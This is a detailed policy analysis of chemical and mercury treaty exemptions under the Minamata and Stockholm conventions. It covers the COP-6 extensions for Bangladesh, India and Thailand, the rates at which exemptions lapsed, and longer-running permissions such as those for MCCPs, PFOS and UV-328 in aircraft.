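The COP had to judge whether alternatives were available for nine groups of products, and Bangladesh had no information about any of them. It may well have been unable to pay for the research. Bangladesh gave one answer for all nine groups, although the reasons for importing a specialised switch are very unlikely to be the same as those for making skin-lightening cream. It also set no dates for the planned steps.

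India presented its request in a conference room paper, which is circulated at the meeting itself, so delegates had much less time to study it than Thailand's. It asked for five more years for six categories and said it needed the time to apply the phase-out in rural and remote regions.

That could justify continued supply to places where replacements are slow to arrive. It does not explain why India needed to export the products, which its eventual extension also allows. India had at least narrowed its claim, since its first exemption covered every listed product.

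### The objections at COP-6

The COP debated the requests on 4 November. The African Group, which negotiates for African countries, argued that the requests did not meet the treaty's criteria. It suggested referring all three countries to the Implementation and Compliance Committee, an elected body that examines parties' difficulties in meeting their obligations and makes recommendations. Switzerland, Uruguay and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental organisation, supported this. The United States opposed it and wanted the COP to decide on the requests itself.

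The African Group's members had some standing to complain, because Botswana, Eswatini, Ghana, Lesotho and Madagascar held product exemptions that ended on the same day and had not asked for more time.

Referring the requests elsewhere would have amounted to refusing them, because the applicants' exemptions had eight weeks left and the next COP was almost two years away. From 1 January 2026 the three governments would have had to stop the trade or break the treaty.

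NRDC warned the COP against setting an unfortunate precedent with the first extensions under Article 6. The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), a network of environmental groups, argued that countries had had ample time to prepare and that earlier COPs had already confirmed that alternatives were available. It added that some applicants had received funding to phase the products out. This is directly relevant to the first of the three points, because a party that received funding should be able to describe what it did with the money. The argument applies less well to Bangladesh, whose bid to the treaty's own programme had failed.

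IPEN also raised a problem outside the three criteria. In its statement to the COP, published in *Interventions*, it alleged that some countries imported mercury under their exemptions while also exporting mercury to countries with small-scale gold mining, where miners use it to separate gold from ore. IPEN named no country and gave no quantities, so the allegation is hard to assess. But it did identify a gap in the rules, since Article 6 does not require an applicant to say where its mercury comes from or how it will prevent diversion. IPEN wanted parties with exemptions to disclose their sources and publish the names of registered importers and exporters.

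COP President Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile asked the three applicants to consult the other delegations and see whether they could reach consensus. He gave the African Group's request for a clear procedure to a separate small group led by Eva Šalplachtová of Czechia.

### What the COP granted

The COP extended exemptions for all three countries on 7 November, in the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025). Delegates adopted the decision without further discussion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Since it needed consensus, any of the earlier objectors could have blocked it.

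In its decision, the COP welcomed revised requests from two of the three countries, which added information on the points in paragraph 6. The decision did not name the two, but the register suggests they were Bangladesh and India. Both received less than they had first requested, while Thailand received all six of its categories for the full five years.

| Party | First request at COP-6 | Extension |
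|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Nine categories in writing, seven in the debate, all for five years | Import only: high-pressure mercury vapour lamps until 2027; switches and relays until 2028; batteries until 2030; pesticides, biocides and topical antiseptics until 2030 |
| India | Six categories for five years | Manufacture, import and export until 2030: switches and relays; high-pressure mercury vapour lamps; topical antiseptics; non-electronic measuring devices |
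| Thailand | Six categories for five years | Manufacture, import and export of all six until 2030 |

The negotiations changed Bangladesh's exemptions most. It gave up manufacture and export altogether, dropped cosmetics, and accepted early end dates for two categories. On 3 November Bangladesh had spoken in favour of an African Group proposal for stronger action against mercury in cosmetics, less than two months after asking in writing to keep making and exporting them until 2030. For each country, the register lists the same products as *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6*, by the Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of organisations campaigning against mercury.

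Parts of Bangladesh's extension may be of little use. Article 4 bans exports as well as imports, so a supplier in another party generally needs its own exemption. India and Thailand can export switches and mercury vapour lamps to Bangladesh. But no other party has an extended exemption for pesticides or for batteries with a 2020 phase-out date, so Bangladesh would mostly have to buy these from countries outside the treaty.

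It is hard to tell how much the revised requests improved on the first ones. The COP granted the extensions "as requested" in the annexes to UNEP/MC/COP.6/28. In August 2026, nine months later, the register still listed that document as "to be issued". The public could look up which products the COP had exempted, but could not use the register to read the justifications it had accepted.

The reductions suggest that the objections had some effect. In three days, delegations with no expert committee to advise them got one applicant to drop more than half of its request. But their pressure was not closely matched to the evidence. Thailand kept its exemption for thermometers even though its regulator had found no registered mercury thermometers.

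### A timetable for future requests

On the same day, the COP adopted a timetable for extension requests in the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025). A party should submit its request at least two months, and preferably at least six, before the last COP meeting before the exemption expires. The COP expects information on all three points in paragraph 6 for each product or process. The secretariat may consult the applicant, and the COP considers the request at its next meeting.

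None of the requests at COP-6 would have met the six-month preference. Thailand wrote a little over three months before the meeting and would have met the minimum. The final version of Bangladesh's request, which arrived seven weeks before the meeting, and India's conference room paper would both have been late. Bangladesh also gave a single set of answers for nine categories, which would not have met the COP's current expectations.

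Stockholm's twelve-month deadline leaves time for other governments to comment and for the secretariat to write a review, two steps that Minamata's timetable doesn't include. If a party waits until Minamata's two-month deadline, other delegations have only a few weeks to check its statements after the secretariat has processed the document. But the applicant can use more recent information than it could under Stockholm.

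The exemptions for chlor-alkali production, which expire at the end of 2030, will be an early test of the timetable. If COP-8 opens in early September 2029, extension requests must arrive by early July that year, and preferably by early March. Under Stockholm's rule, the deadline would have been September 2028. Any extension would end by 31 December 2035.

The African Group had asked for clear procedures, and the COP set a deadline for requests and an expectation about what they should contain. The COP did not say what happens if a request arrives late or leaves questions unanswered. Article 6 contains no deadline, so the COP could probably still accept a late request. The COP also left out IPEN's proposals on disclosing mercury sources and traders.

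### Whether new parties can still register

In Decision MC-6/7, the COP also noted, citing paragraph 8 of Article 6, that after 31 December 2025 no state may register an exemption from the 2020 phase-out dates for products. This provision is hard to reconcile with the treaty.

Paragraph 8 closes registration five years after the phase-out date. After that, a state joining the treaty can register for a product only if a party still has an extended exemption for it, and the new exemption ends ten years after the phase-out date. No party obtained an extension for acetaldehyde production, which had a 2018 phase-out date, so registration for it closed permanently at the end of 2023.

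The products with a 2020 phase-out date are different because the COP had just granted three extensions. Annex A originally listed nine categories with that date, and the extensions cover at least part of every category except cosmetics. Under the wording of paragraph 8, a state that joined in 2028 could register an exemption for switches and relays until the end of 2030 without the COP's agreement, which Bangladesh, India and Thailand needed.

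This question matters only for states that join the treaty after 2025. Countries that were already parties could register exemptions for the original products only when they joined, so their opportunity had passed.

A new party probably keeps its right to register an exemption, because the exception in paragraph 8 is explicit and the COP can't remove a treaty right by noting that it does not exist. The COP cited the paragraph without explaining why the exception did not apply. It also only "noted" that registration was closed, whereas it "decided" to grant the extensions. In the COP's defence, lawyers can treat a decision adopted by consensus as evidence of how the parties understand their treaty, and closing registration stops one country's extension from reopening the ban for others. The secretariat would face the problem first, because it maintains the register and would have to choose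 whether to enter the new party's exemption.

The exception is sensible because it gives a new party the same end date as existing parties that have received the full extension, so a government still using a product has less reason to stay outside the treaty. The ten-year limit restricts how much extra use the exception allows. A state that joined in 2028 would get less than three years of exemption, and one that joined after 2030 would get none.

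### Mexico's chlor-alkali plants

The Minamata Convention prohibits mercury in chlor-alkali production after 2025. The register lists exemptions for this process until 2030 for Argentina, Ghana, Iran, Peru and the United States. Mexico needed more time to end this use of mercury but had no exemption. It would have had to register for one when it became a party.

Mexico instead presented the Implementation and Compliance Committee with a strategy for ending the use. The committee welcomed the strategy and recommended that Mexico carry it out by 2028. Its rapporteur, Musa Kuzumila Ngunila of Tanzania, reported this to COP-6 on 5 November 2025. The deadline was still eight weeks away, but the committee was already planning for Mexico to miss it. The COP took note of the recommendation.

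Since 1 January 2026 Mexico has had a duty not to allow mercury in chlor-alkali production. Any plant that still uses it puts the country in breach, even though the committee has set a target date for ending the use. The five parties with exemptions can legally allow the use until the end of 2030, and could ask for an extension until 2035. Yet the committee wants Mexico to stop at least two years before the others have to. The committee also had a strategy from Mexico to examine, whereas a party registering an exemption only has to explain why it needs one, and does not have to present a plan for ending the use unless it asks for an extension.

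A party without an exemption can also find it harder to obtain mercury. Article 3 of the treaty lets a party export mercury to another party only for a use the treaty allows the importing party, or for environmentally sound interim storage. Other parties therefore can't lawfully supply Mexico with mercury for its chlor-alkali plants after 2025, but they can supply Peru or the United States if those governments consent in writing.

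The African Group's proposal would have put Bangladesh, India and Thailand in a similar position to Mexico's. They might have received a target date and advice from the committee, but their continued use would have breached the treaty from 1 January 2026.

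## Which exemptions ended on time

Almost every Stockholm exemption that has reached its expiry date has lapsed. By late 2026, 167 had lapsed and the Republic of Korea had obtained extensions for two. Under the Minamata Convention, 66 lapsed and the Conference of the Parties (COP) extended 14. These figures show when legal permission ended, but there is much less evidence about whether countries stopped using the chemicals.

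### Counting the entries

The figures come from counting entries in the March to October 2026 versions of the two treaties' registers and the Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions*.

| | Stockholm | Minamata |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that have registered exemptions | 29 | 14 |
| Entries registered | 256 | 85 |
| Lapsed on the expiry date | 167 | 66 |
| Withdrawn early | 5 | 0 |
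| Extended, at least in part | 2 | 14 |
| Still in their original period | 82 | 5 |

A Stockholm entry is one line in the register, usually for one party and one use of a chemical, with production on a separate line. Viet Nam has 24 entries for the industrial chemical PFOS because it registered both production and use for all 12 available purposes. Counting each party only once per chemical reduces the Stockholm total from 256 to 90 and raises the share of Korea's two extensions from under 1% to about 2%.

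For Minamata, an entry is one product category or process registered by one party. Four parties registered every listed product, so each accounts for nine entries. Of the 13 parties with product exemptions, three got an extension and ten lost all their exemptions at the end of 2025. The Minamata register also includes Ghana's and India's exemptions for acetaldehyde production, which lapsed in 2023.

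The Stockholm list of expired exemptions has 159 entries that name a party, but it omits two Chinese entries for the flame retardant decaBDE that appear in the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions*. It also omits four entries for withdrawals by Canada and the EU, which cover two groups of older flame retardants. One Vietnamese entry on the list is still in force, according to the register. Eight Korean exemptions for PFOA have reached their expiry date since the list's April 2026 version.

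The count leaves out notifications that a party withdrew only to replace them. The Stockholm Convention's *Withdrawal from the Register of specific exemptions* shows such replacements by Japan and Brazil. The count also leaves out any current PFOS exemptions other than Korea's for firefighting foam, so the true total may be a little higher.

Some parties gained time that the count doesn't show. A party that chose an early expiry date can move it back, within the five years, without asking the COP. The UK did this for PFOA in protective clothing, when regulations from its environment department, Defra (2023), moved the end date from 4 July 2023 to 3 December 2025. The minister signed them on 29 June, five days before the old date.

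### Termite poisons and DDT in 2009

Five parties held the 11 exemptions that ended on 17 May 2009, five years after the Stockholm Convention entered into force. Most were for termite poisons. China made about 500 tonnes of chlordane oil a year in six factories and used nearly all of it to protect houses. It also made 10 to 30 tonnes of mirex. Australia used mirex as bait for the giant termite in its northern regions.

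Zambia used 5,000 litres of chlordane a year and said it had no cost-effective alternative. Botswana wanted time to educate the public and research alternatives as it prepared a ban. Australia was also looking for a replacement. The list does not show what any of these countries used after 2009 or whether their stocks ran out. The main evidence that they stopped is therefore that they no longer had legal permission and none of them obtained an extension.

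The exemptions for turning DDT into the pesticide dicofol ended on the same day. India, which had registered 150,000 kilograms of DDT for this purpose, could still make dicofol, but only in closed systems, under its separate permission for closed-system intermediates. In China, about 60% of the DDT used for dicofol went through processes that were not closed, so those factories would have had to change their process or stop.

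### Lindane against lice and scabies

Canada, China, Nigeria and Sri Lanka registered exemptions for lindane as a second-line treatment for head lice and scabies. Nigeria notified the secretariat in June 2011, giving "No alternative" as its reason. It withdrew the exemption in October 2012 and listed alternative medicines in its withdrawal notification. Nigeria had also been discouraging the use of lindane because lice were becoming resistant and the drug was toxic.

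This is good evidence that Nigeria had a substitute, but a stated reason may reveal little about need. Nigeria may have found the alternatives during those 16 months, or it may have registered before checking what was available.

Sri Lanka also reported that it had no alternatives, and used 137 kilograms. Its exemption lapsed in August 2015 without a request for more time. Canada predicted when it registered that its small remaining use would end within the five years, and its exemption lapsed in April 2016. China's exemption ended in March 2019. None of these three entries includes a later report on whether doctors or pharmacies stopped supplying the drug.

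### Endosulfan on coffee and cotton

When the COP banned the insecticide endosulfan in 2011, it exempted use on a long list of crops, from apples to wheat (*Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention*, Canada Treaty Series, 2022). Only four parties appear on the list of expired endosulfan exemptions, and none registered for apples, jute or mustard. Some of the exemptions may therefore never have been needed.

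Costa Rica used about 66,000 kilograms of endosulfan a year against insects that bore into coffee plants. It chose a two-year exemption, ending in October 2014, to give growers time to change their methods and companies time to register new products. China registered an exemption for cotton and tobacco and kept it until March 2019.

Guatemala made the most detailed case for continued use. It said endosulfan was the only product that controlled the coffee berry borer, a beetle that attacks the fruit. Treating all 299,000 hectares of conventional coffee would have taken 508,300 litres. Growers had cut that by 75%, to 127,075 litres, by sampling plantations, removing pests by hand, using biological controls and spraying only infested areas. Guatemala's exemption lapsed in December 2019. The growers' other methods could have replaced some of the remaining spraying, but the entry does not show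 whether they did.

Zambia registered an endosulfan exemption for the widest range of crops, as a precaution. It planned to return to endosulfan only if pests became resistant to the alternatives. When the exemption lapsed in October 2018, Zambia may have lost a reserve option rather than a chemical farmers were using.

### PFOS in carpets, textiles and paper

In 2015 the COP closed six groups of PFOS uses to new registrations. Iran, Nigeria and Viet Nam had held all 24 entries for those uses, and the entries expired on 26 August that year.

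None of the three countries knew or reported how much PFOS it used. Nigeria wrote that it had no alternative for now. Viet Nam wrote "Still in use" for every purpose and said it was still preparing an inventory. Iran gave "Country data not yet established" as the reason.

Viet Nam's use of PFOS may have narrowed, but the evidence is weak. When it registered PFOS again under the rules that applied from December 2020, it gave only metal plating and firefighting foam as examples of continuing use and did not mention carpets, textiles or paper. These examples were not exhaustive, and Viet Nam was still investigating where PFOS was present. For Iran and Nigeria, the list contains nothing about what manufacturers used instead.

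### A substitute that the COP also banned

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins were listed in 2017 with nine permitted uses. In a press release on the listing, *Loopholes for DecaBDE and SCCPs Undercut Treaty Additions*, the campaign network IPEN objected to extensive loopholes. Yet both parties registered for exemptions let them end in December 2023. One of them, Viet Nam, had estimated its use at 15,000 tonnes a year.

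China registered on 6 June 2023 and kept its exemption only until 31 December, slightly longer than the COP had expected. The COP had noted that no party would hold an exemption for these chemicals from 18 December, and had barred new registrations from that date.

Manufacturers often replaced short-chain chlorinated paraffins with medium-chain ones, which have similar uses, according to IPEN (2025). World production of the medium-chain group now exceeds that of the short-chain group. The short-chain exemptions ended on time, but the replacement was another persistent organic pollutant. In May 2025 the COP banned it too, and governments had to negotiate a new set of exemptions.

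### Few extensions, but no refusals

Across both treaties, the COPs have extended 16 of the 341 registered entries, or about 5%. But all four parties that had requested extensions by the end of 2025 received at least part of what they asked for.

The success rate depends on what counts as a request. Korea asked for two exemptions and got both. Bangladesh, India and Thailand first asked to exempt 21 product categories between them and got 14, some with a narrower scope. Counting first requests, the parties obtained 16 of 23 entries, or 70%. The 100% figure leaves out the claims that Bangladesh and India gave up in negotiations.

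A perfect success rate also provides little information about parties that did not ask. Both COPs had to agree by consensus, so a government that expected an objection had good reason not to file. If only governments confident of approval apply, even a very strict COP will approve every request. The European Union considered an extension for firefighting foam but didn't ask for one, and the success rate doesn't reflect that decision.

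The 5% extension rate could be low because parties found substitutes, registered exemptions they never needed, or kept using the chemical after the exemption lapsed. The rate also counts 87 entries, out of 341, that had not yet come up for a decision. Among entries that had reached their expiry date, the COPs extended about 1% under Stockholm and 18% under Minamata.

The Minamata share comes almost entirely from one date, 31 December 2025, and one request from Thailand accounts for six of the 14 extended entries. The difference between the treaties is real, but it is too early to treat it as a stable pattern.

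### Did the use stop?

Governments provided the best evidence that exempted activity stopped in the case of HBCD, a flame retardant used in polystyrene building insulation. The EU registered an exemption for 13,000 tonnes a year and set its own expiry date of 21 August 2017, two years before those of several other parties. An authorisation under EU chemicals law ended on the same day, so companies also lost their domestic permission.

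China announced in December 2016 that it would ban the production, use and trade of HBCD from 26 December 2021, which gave companies five years' notice. After the decaBDE exemption ended, China reported that it had fully phased out production, use and trade of that chemical. These statements are more useful than an expiry date alone, but they come from the government whose compliance is in question. The register does not include inspections, factory records or product tests to support them.

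Mexico's exemption for pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, should have been easier to check, because an inspector would have had to visit only one factory to see whether production had stopped. Mexico registered the exemption for a plant run by the company KMG, which made 6,800 tonnes a year there and shipped almost all of it to the United States to treat utility poles. The exemption lapsed in December 2021, but the entry has no record of an inspection or a closure. The United States is not bound by the Stockholm Convention, so the lapse did not prohibit its utilities from using the chemical.

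Many other entries give no quantity for the period when the use was legal, and the register gives no figure for use after expiry. Without a starting figure, later import or production data can't show how much use fell.

In 2022, 33 of the 113 Minamata parties that had submitted national reports had not yet taken measures to implement the 2020 phase-out of mercury products, according to *New mercury-added products to be phased out globally by 2025*, an article in the convention's *Progress Report 2022*. The secretariat planned an EU-funded workshop to help parties meet the deadline, which had already passed.

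Exemptions can explain only some of these cases. In total, 13 parties registered product exemptions, and one of them, Bangladesh, had not yet joined the treaty in 2022. Even if the other 12 were all among the 33, that leaves 21 parties, nearly a fifth of those that reported, with neither measures in place nor an exemption.

The figure does not show that all 21 still traded in mercury products. A country with no factories and few imports might have seen little need for a new law. But without such a law, customs officers may have no power to stop a shipment. The figure also covers only parties that sent reports, and the others may well have done less.

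No later equivalent figure appears to be public. Repeating the 2022 count would be the simplest way to find out whether the ten parties that lost all their product exemptions at the end of 2025 have laws to enforce the ban.

There is little evidence of continued trade. At COP-6, IPEN alleged that some countries with exemptions also exported mercury to gold-mining regions, but it didn't name them. Its studies had found decaBDE and short-chain paraffins in children's toys by 2017, but that was before the Stockholm Convention's bans on them took effect. Similar tests on toys made after 2023 would be more informative if researchers could rule out recycled plastic as the source.

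### Why parties let exemptions lapse

**Substitutes** explain several of the best-documented cases. Nigeria had other medicines, and the EU set its HBCD date to give industry time to complete its transition. For PFOA, the European health and environment network HEAL argued in *NGO Comments on EU Draft PFOA Law* (2019) that manufacturers already sold approved medical devices made without it. HEAL also noted that the industry association FluoroCouncil had strongly opposed exemptions for making certain fluorinated plastics. Companies that have already paid to switch have a commercial reason to want their competitors to switch too.

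Korea's choice of what to request supports this explanation. It held nine PFOA exemptions that were due to expire on 2 June 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention. It asked for more time only for firefighting foam and let the other eight lapse, including those for semiconductors and medical devices. Korea was already preparing a request, so adding more uses would probably have taken little extra work. But it may have feared that a longer list would endanger the foam extension.

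**Precautionary registrations** are another, probably important, reason for lapses. Governments do not have to show need when they register, so they lose little by claiming a use they are unsure about. Argentina, for example, registered PFOA foam although nobody in the country appeared to import or use it. It wanted the exemption until it could confirm that no installation contained the foam. If it finds none, it will have no reason to ask for an extension.

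The burden of requesting an extension probably matters more under Stockholm. Requests are due a year ahead, and only one of the 24 parties whose exemptions reached expiry submitted one. Under Minamata, where the first applicants had much shorter deadlines, three of 13 parties asked for extensions. Bangladesh obtained a partial extension even though its first request contained almost no market data. The comparison involves few parties and different substances, so it is only suggestive.

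Russia registered an exemption for 500 tonnes a year of polychlorinated naphthalenes, which it used to make other chemicals, for ["5 years with possible extension"]. It therefore had an extension in mind from the start, but it never requested one, and the exemption ended in November 2025. The Stockholm Convention register shows only that the exemption ended, not why. Russia may have changed its process, closed production or decided that the request was not worth the effort.

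The European Commission saw the risk of setting a precedent as one of several drawbacks to requesting an extension, so it is impossible to tell how much that risk mattered on its own.

In a submission on the plastics additive UV-328, the campaign group IPEN (2025) warned that adding an exemption after a listing would set a precedent, encouraging requests for new uses of old pollutants and slowing future listings. The COP added the exemption anyway. If fear of being first had held parties back, requests should become more common now that Korea has succeeded. The chemicals listed in 2023 will provide the first good test, because many of their exemptions expire in 2030.

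Weak reporting could let a government avoid choosing between ending a use and requesting an extension. If it has no inventory, it may not know which companies still use a chemical, and other parties are unlikely to find out. Iran and Viet Nam both registered for PFOS without this information, though their entries do not show that either country continued a banned use after 2015. A government without an inventory would also struggle to justify an extension, because it could not say how much of the chemical it needed or who needed it.

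## How permission can outlast the five-year limit

Korea's four extra years for firefighting foam are short compared with what parties have obtained without an ordinary extension. When the Conference of the Parties (COP) banned medium-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2025, it allowed some military uses until 2041. It has left one use of PFOS without an end date, and it has reopened a listing to add an exemption for aircraft. Several parties opted out of that listing. Under the Minamata Convention, the ban on mercury in vinyl chloride production starts only after that convention's COP finds the alternatives feasible, and dentists may still use mercury fillings for some patients after the 2034 phase-out date.

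### Recycling flame retardants until 2030

The COP can write a later expiry date into the annex when it lists a chemical. In 2009 it listed two groups of brominated diphenyl ethers (BDEs), which are flame retardants found in older plastics and electronics. It gave no exemption for producing them but let parties recycle articles containing them until 2030. The listings took effect on 26 August 2010, according to the UK Government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), so the exemption can last about 20 years.

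A party that uses the exemption must notify the secretariat and make sure that the recycling is environmentally sound and does not recover the flame retardants for reuse. It must also act against exports of recycled articles that contain more of the chemicals than it permits on its own market. Because the exporting country's limit applies, a country with a lenient limit can export goods that a stricter country would not allow its own companies to sell.

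The chemicals were already in cars and electronics when the COP banned them. The main argument for the exemption is that without it, recyclers would have to find and remove the contaminated plastic before processing the rest, and many countries can't do this. In 2025 the COP was still asking the secretariat to help parties identify BDEs in products.

The argument against exempting recycling is that it puts a persistent chemical into new products. A plastic item made in 2029 could stay in someone's home long after the exemption ends, and neither the owner nor the next recycler is likely to know that it contains the chemical.

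At every second meeting, the COP evaluates progress and reviews whether parties still need the exemption. In May 2025 it encouraged registered parties to stop this recycling as soon as possible and by 2030 at the latest, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The next evaluation is due at COP-14, the last regular meeting before the exemption ends. Under the annex, the exemption expires in 2030 "in any case", so a party that wanted to continue would have to persuade the others to amend the annex.

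### Spare parts and military equipment until 2041

Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) make plastics flexible and durable, and are also used in sealants, metalworking fluids and ammunition. The COP listed them in May 2025 with several end dates. South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment gives the treaty wording in a notice to companies, *Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions available* (2026).

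| Permitted use of MCCPs | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|
| Uses with no separate date, such as leather treatment and flexible PVC in construction | Five years after the listing takes effect |
| Metalworking fluids for heavy-duty processes | 2036 |
| Plastic and rubber in replacement parts for vehicles, medical electronics, aerospace and defence | End of the article's service life or 2041, whichever comes first |
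| Pyrotechnic defence devices in ammunition | 2041 |
| Coatings that protect space and defence equipment from extreme temperatures | 2041 |
| Coatings and paint for repairing space and defence equipment | End of the equipment's service life, with a COP review by 2041 |

If the listing takes effect in December 2026, as the chlorpyrifos listing does, the 2041 dates allow about 15 years of use.

The exemption for repair coatings could last much longer. The COP has to review it by 2041 but does not have to end it then. The exemption applies only where the manufacturer originally used MCCPs in the equipment, but this may not confine it to old equipment, because manufacturers can use MCCPs in heat-protective coatings until 2041. On a literal reading, an army could buy a vehicle with such a coating in 2040 and repair it with MCCPs for the rest of its service life.

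The COP had set open-ended dates of this kind before. When it banned the flame retardant decaBDE in 2017, it allowed its use in spare parts for certain aircraft until the end of their service life. The aircraft type had to be approved before December 2022. An airliner built in 2020 could fly until 2050, and the exemption for its parts would last as long.

Late expiry dates are easiest to justify for spare parts. A replacement has to fit and perform like the original, and redesigning and recertifying a part for a small number of old machines can cost more than the parts are worth. Demand also falls as owners retire the equipment. Late dates are harder to justify for ammunition and heat-protective coatings, because manufacturers can put the chemical into new products for as long as the exemption lasts.

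Critics objected mainly to how the COP reached these exemptions. The POPs Review Committee (POPRC) is supposed to recommend any "narrow allowances for continued short-term use", in the words of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. For both MCCPs and chlorpyrifos, delegates added many exemptions during the COP, including many that the committee had not considered necessary. The MCCP talks also ran into the second week, after many delegations' experts had gone home, so only a few of the remaining delegates understood the technical details.

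Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, made a similar objection when interviewed for *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* (Krishnamurthy, 2025). She said that exemptions added at the COP let political choices undermine the scientific recommendation, and that companies have no incentive to make safer alternatives unless rules restrict the harmful chemical. If she is right, a 2041 date delays that incentive for the uses where alternatives are hardest to develop.

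At the end of the meeting the European Union asked parties to stop adding exemptions in this way. An observer pointed out that the EU had itself requested defence exemptions for MCCPs.

The COP will review the need for the ammunition devices and heat-protective coatings at COP-15 and at every second meeting after that, with a report from the POPRC. The annex does not require the same recurring review for replacement parts.

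The listing also allows some MCCPs in other products. A mixture can contain up to 3% MCCPs by weight and still count as having only unintentional traces. The COP aims to lower this limit over time, starting with a review at COP-14, which Dubrova and Allan (2025) expect in 2029.

### PFOS and the four-yearly review

An acceptable purpose has no expiry date. Using DDT against disease-carrying insects is one example, and PFOS once had eight acceptable purposes. When the COP listed PFOS in 2009, it also allowed 12 specific exemptions, subject to the five-year limit.

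A party that needs to use PFOS for an acceptable purpose only has to tell the secretariat, which adds the party to a public register. There is no deadline for joining the register. A party that makes or uses PFOS must report every four years on its progress towards eliminating it.

The COP then evaluates whether parties still need each use. The first evaluation was due by 2015, and another is due every four years. The COP considers the parties' reports, data on production and use, the availability of alternatives, and how well countries can switch to them. Before the 2019 decision, the POPRC assessed the alternatives and made recommendations, and the secretariat wrote a separate evaluation.

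The evaluation doesn't end a permission by itself. To remove a use, the COP has to amend Annex B, as it did in 2019 with decision SC-9/4. That decision changed the eight acceptable purposes as follows:

- **Removed:** photo-imaging, coatings used in making semiconductors, etching agents for some semiconductors and ceramic filters, aviation hydraulic fluids, and certain medical devices.
- **Changed to specific exemptions:** hard metal plating in closed-loop systems, and firefighting foam in installed systems.
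- **Kept:** bait for leaf-cutting ants, now only for agricultural use and only with sulfluramid, an insecticide made from PFOS.

The decision also removed the specific exemptions that were still open, including decorative metal plating, parts for colour printers and chemicals for oil production.

The COP attached conditions to the foam exemption. Parties may not use the foam for training, and may test it only if they contain all releases. They may import or export it only for environmentally sound disposal. By the end of 2022, parties able to do so had to restrict its use to sites that could contain all releases.

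Which of the two kinds of permission a use had made a difference of several years. The specific exemptions for carpets, textiles and similar uses expired in August 2015, but PFOS remained legal in medical devices and aviation hydraulic fluids until the 2019 changes took effect on 3 December 2020. Nobody had to request an extension for those five years, although the register alone can't show how much PFOS companies used in that time.

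SC-9/4 is also good evidence that an open-ended permission need not last forever. In that decision, the COP ended or put a time limit on seven of the eight acceptable purposes. It acted ten years after the listing, with scientific advice, and did not have to guess in 2009 when each industry would find a substitute. The weakness, as with any permission that continues by default, is that opponents of a use have to win an amendment to end or limit it.

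The remaining ant bait shows how much the length of a permission depends on the category first chosen for it. In 2025, parties that wanted chlorpyrifos for leaf-cutting ants received a specific exemption, which will normally end in December 2031. They can use the PFOS-based bait against the same pest indefinitely. Many of them argued that alternatives had not proved effective in their countries, which may explain why the bait is still allowed, but not why only chlorpyrifos has an end date.

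The POPRC's agenda for September 2026 included another evaluation of the need for PFOS, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. The COP's next four-yearly evaluation is due at COP-13 in 2027.

### UV-328 in aircraft

UV-328 protects plastics and coatings from sunlight. The COP listed it in 2023 with exemptions for uses such as vehicle parts and blood collection tubes, but not for aircraft. During the POPRC's review, the airline industry had assured the committee it was already switching to alternatives for its sealing tapes and adhesives.

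The industry association was wrong. After the listing, UV-328 turned up in tapes and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. Many of those countries would have broken the treaty by accepting the planes.

Ethiopia asked COP-12 for a new five-year exemption for UV-328 in aircraft. The argument was that refusing it could hold up thousands of planes to keep a very small quantity of the chemical out of use. Each plane contained only 8 or 9 grams, and the whole group contained at most about 36 kilograms.

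Opponents were more concerned about future requests than about those 36 kilograms. If an industry can get an exemption two years after a ban, it has less reason to give the POPRC accurate information beforehand. Some delegates also worried that companies could use late requests against their competitors. IPEN, the campaign network, argued that a new exemption would penalise companies that had already paid for safer alternatives. It would also create extra work for governments that had included UV-328 in their national plans.

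IPEN also doubted that anyone needed the exemption, noting that no company had applied for authorisation to use UV-328 in the European Economic Area. This is not conclusive, because the industry had failed to notice the chemical in its own products and some companies may not have known that they needed to apply.

Carlini thought Ethiopia should not take all the blame, because airlines' economic interests appeared to be behind the proposal. She warned that the exemption would open the way for parties to revisit other bans.

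The COP adopted the exemption on 9 May 2025 and tried to keep it from becoming a model:

- It covers only the use of UV-328 in named tapes, adhesives and coatings on aircraft, not production.
- It ends by 31 December 2030 "in any case".
- Parties that use it must report every year, with quantities and progress towards a phase-out as far as feasible.
- The POPRC must assess this information and report to COP-13.

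In a linked decision, the COP strongly urged parties not to use the amendment procedure again to add exemptions once the POPRC and the COP have considered a chemical. Colombia welcomed this request and called the situation absolutely extraordinary. Because the COP only urged restraint, a party can still propose another late exemption, and a later COP can adopt it.

POPRC had apparently not published an assessment of the aircraft exemption for UV-328 by early December 2026. The Stockholm Convention's overview of the committee's September meeting lists reviews of PFOS and a pharmaceutical exemption but not UV-328, though the list is not exhaustive.

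There may have been little to assess. If the UN communicated the amendment on the same day as the chlorpyrifos listing, the exemption starts on 16 December 2026. Parties would then have had nothing to report in September, and COP-13 would meet only four months after the exemption starts. The 2030 end date would also give airlines about four years, rather than the five Ethiopia requested.

### Opting out of a listing

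Several parties opted out of the whole UV-328 listing without waiting for the aircraft exemption, because they had planes on order, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Article 22 of the Stockholm Convention lets a party opt out of a listing during the year before it takes effect, by notifying the UN in writing that it can't accept the listing. The party doesn't need anyone's permission, and the notice has no expiry date. If the party later withdraws the notice, the listing then applies to it.

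The UV-328 case shows that this option can be too broad for a narrow problem. A government that wanted to accept planes with a few grams of UV-328 each had to refuse the whole listing. It then had no duty under the treaty to restrict UV-328 in cars, plastics or anything else. But the aircraft exemption covers a short list of uses, requires annual reports and ends in 2030. These limits were a good practical reason to grant the exemption, if it persuades the governments that refused the listing to accept it. The treaty does not require them to do so, even after 2030.

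The opt-out rule itself also has a good argument in its favor. A new listing binds 186 parties, most of them without separate ratification, and governments might never have accepted such a fast procedure without the right to refuse a particular ban. A state that opts out of one chemical is still bound by the rules on the others.

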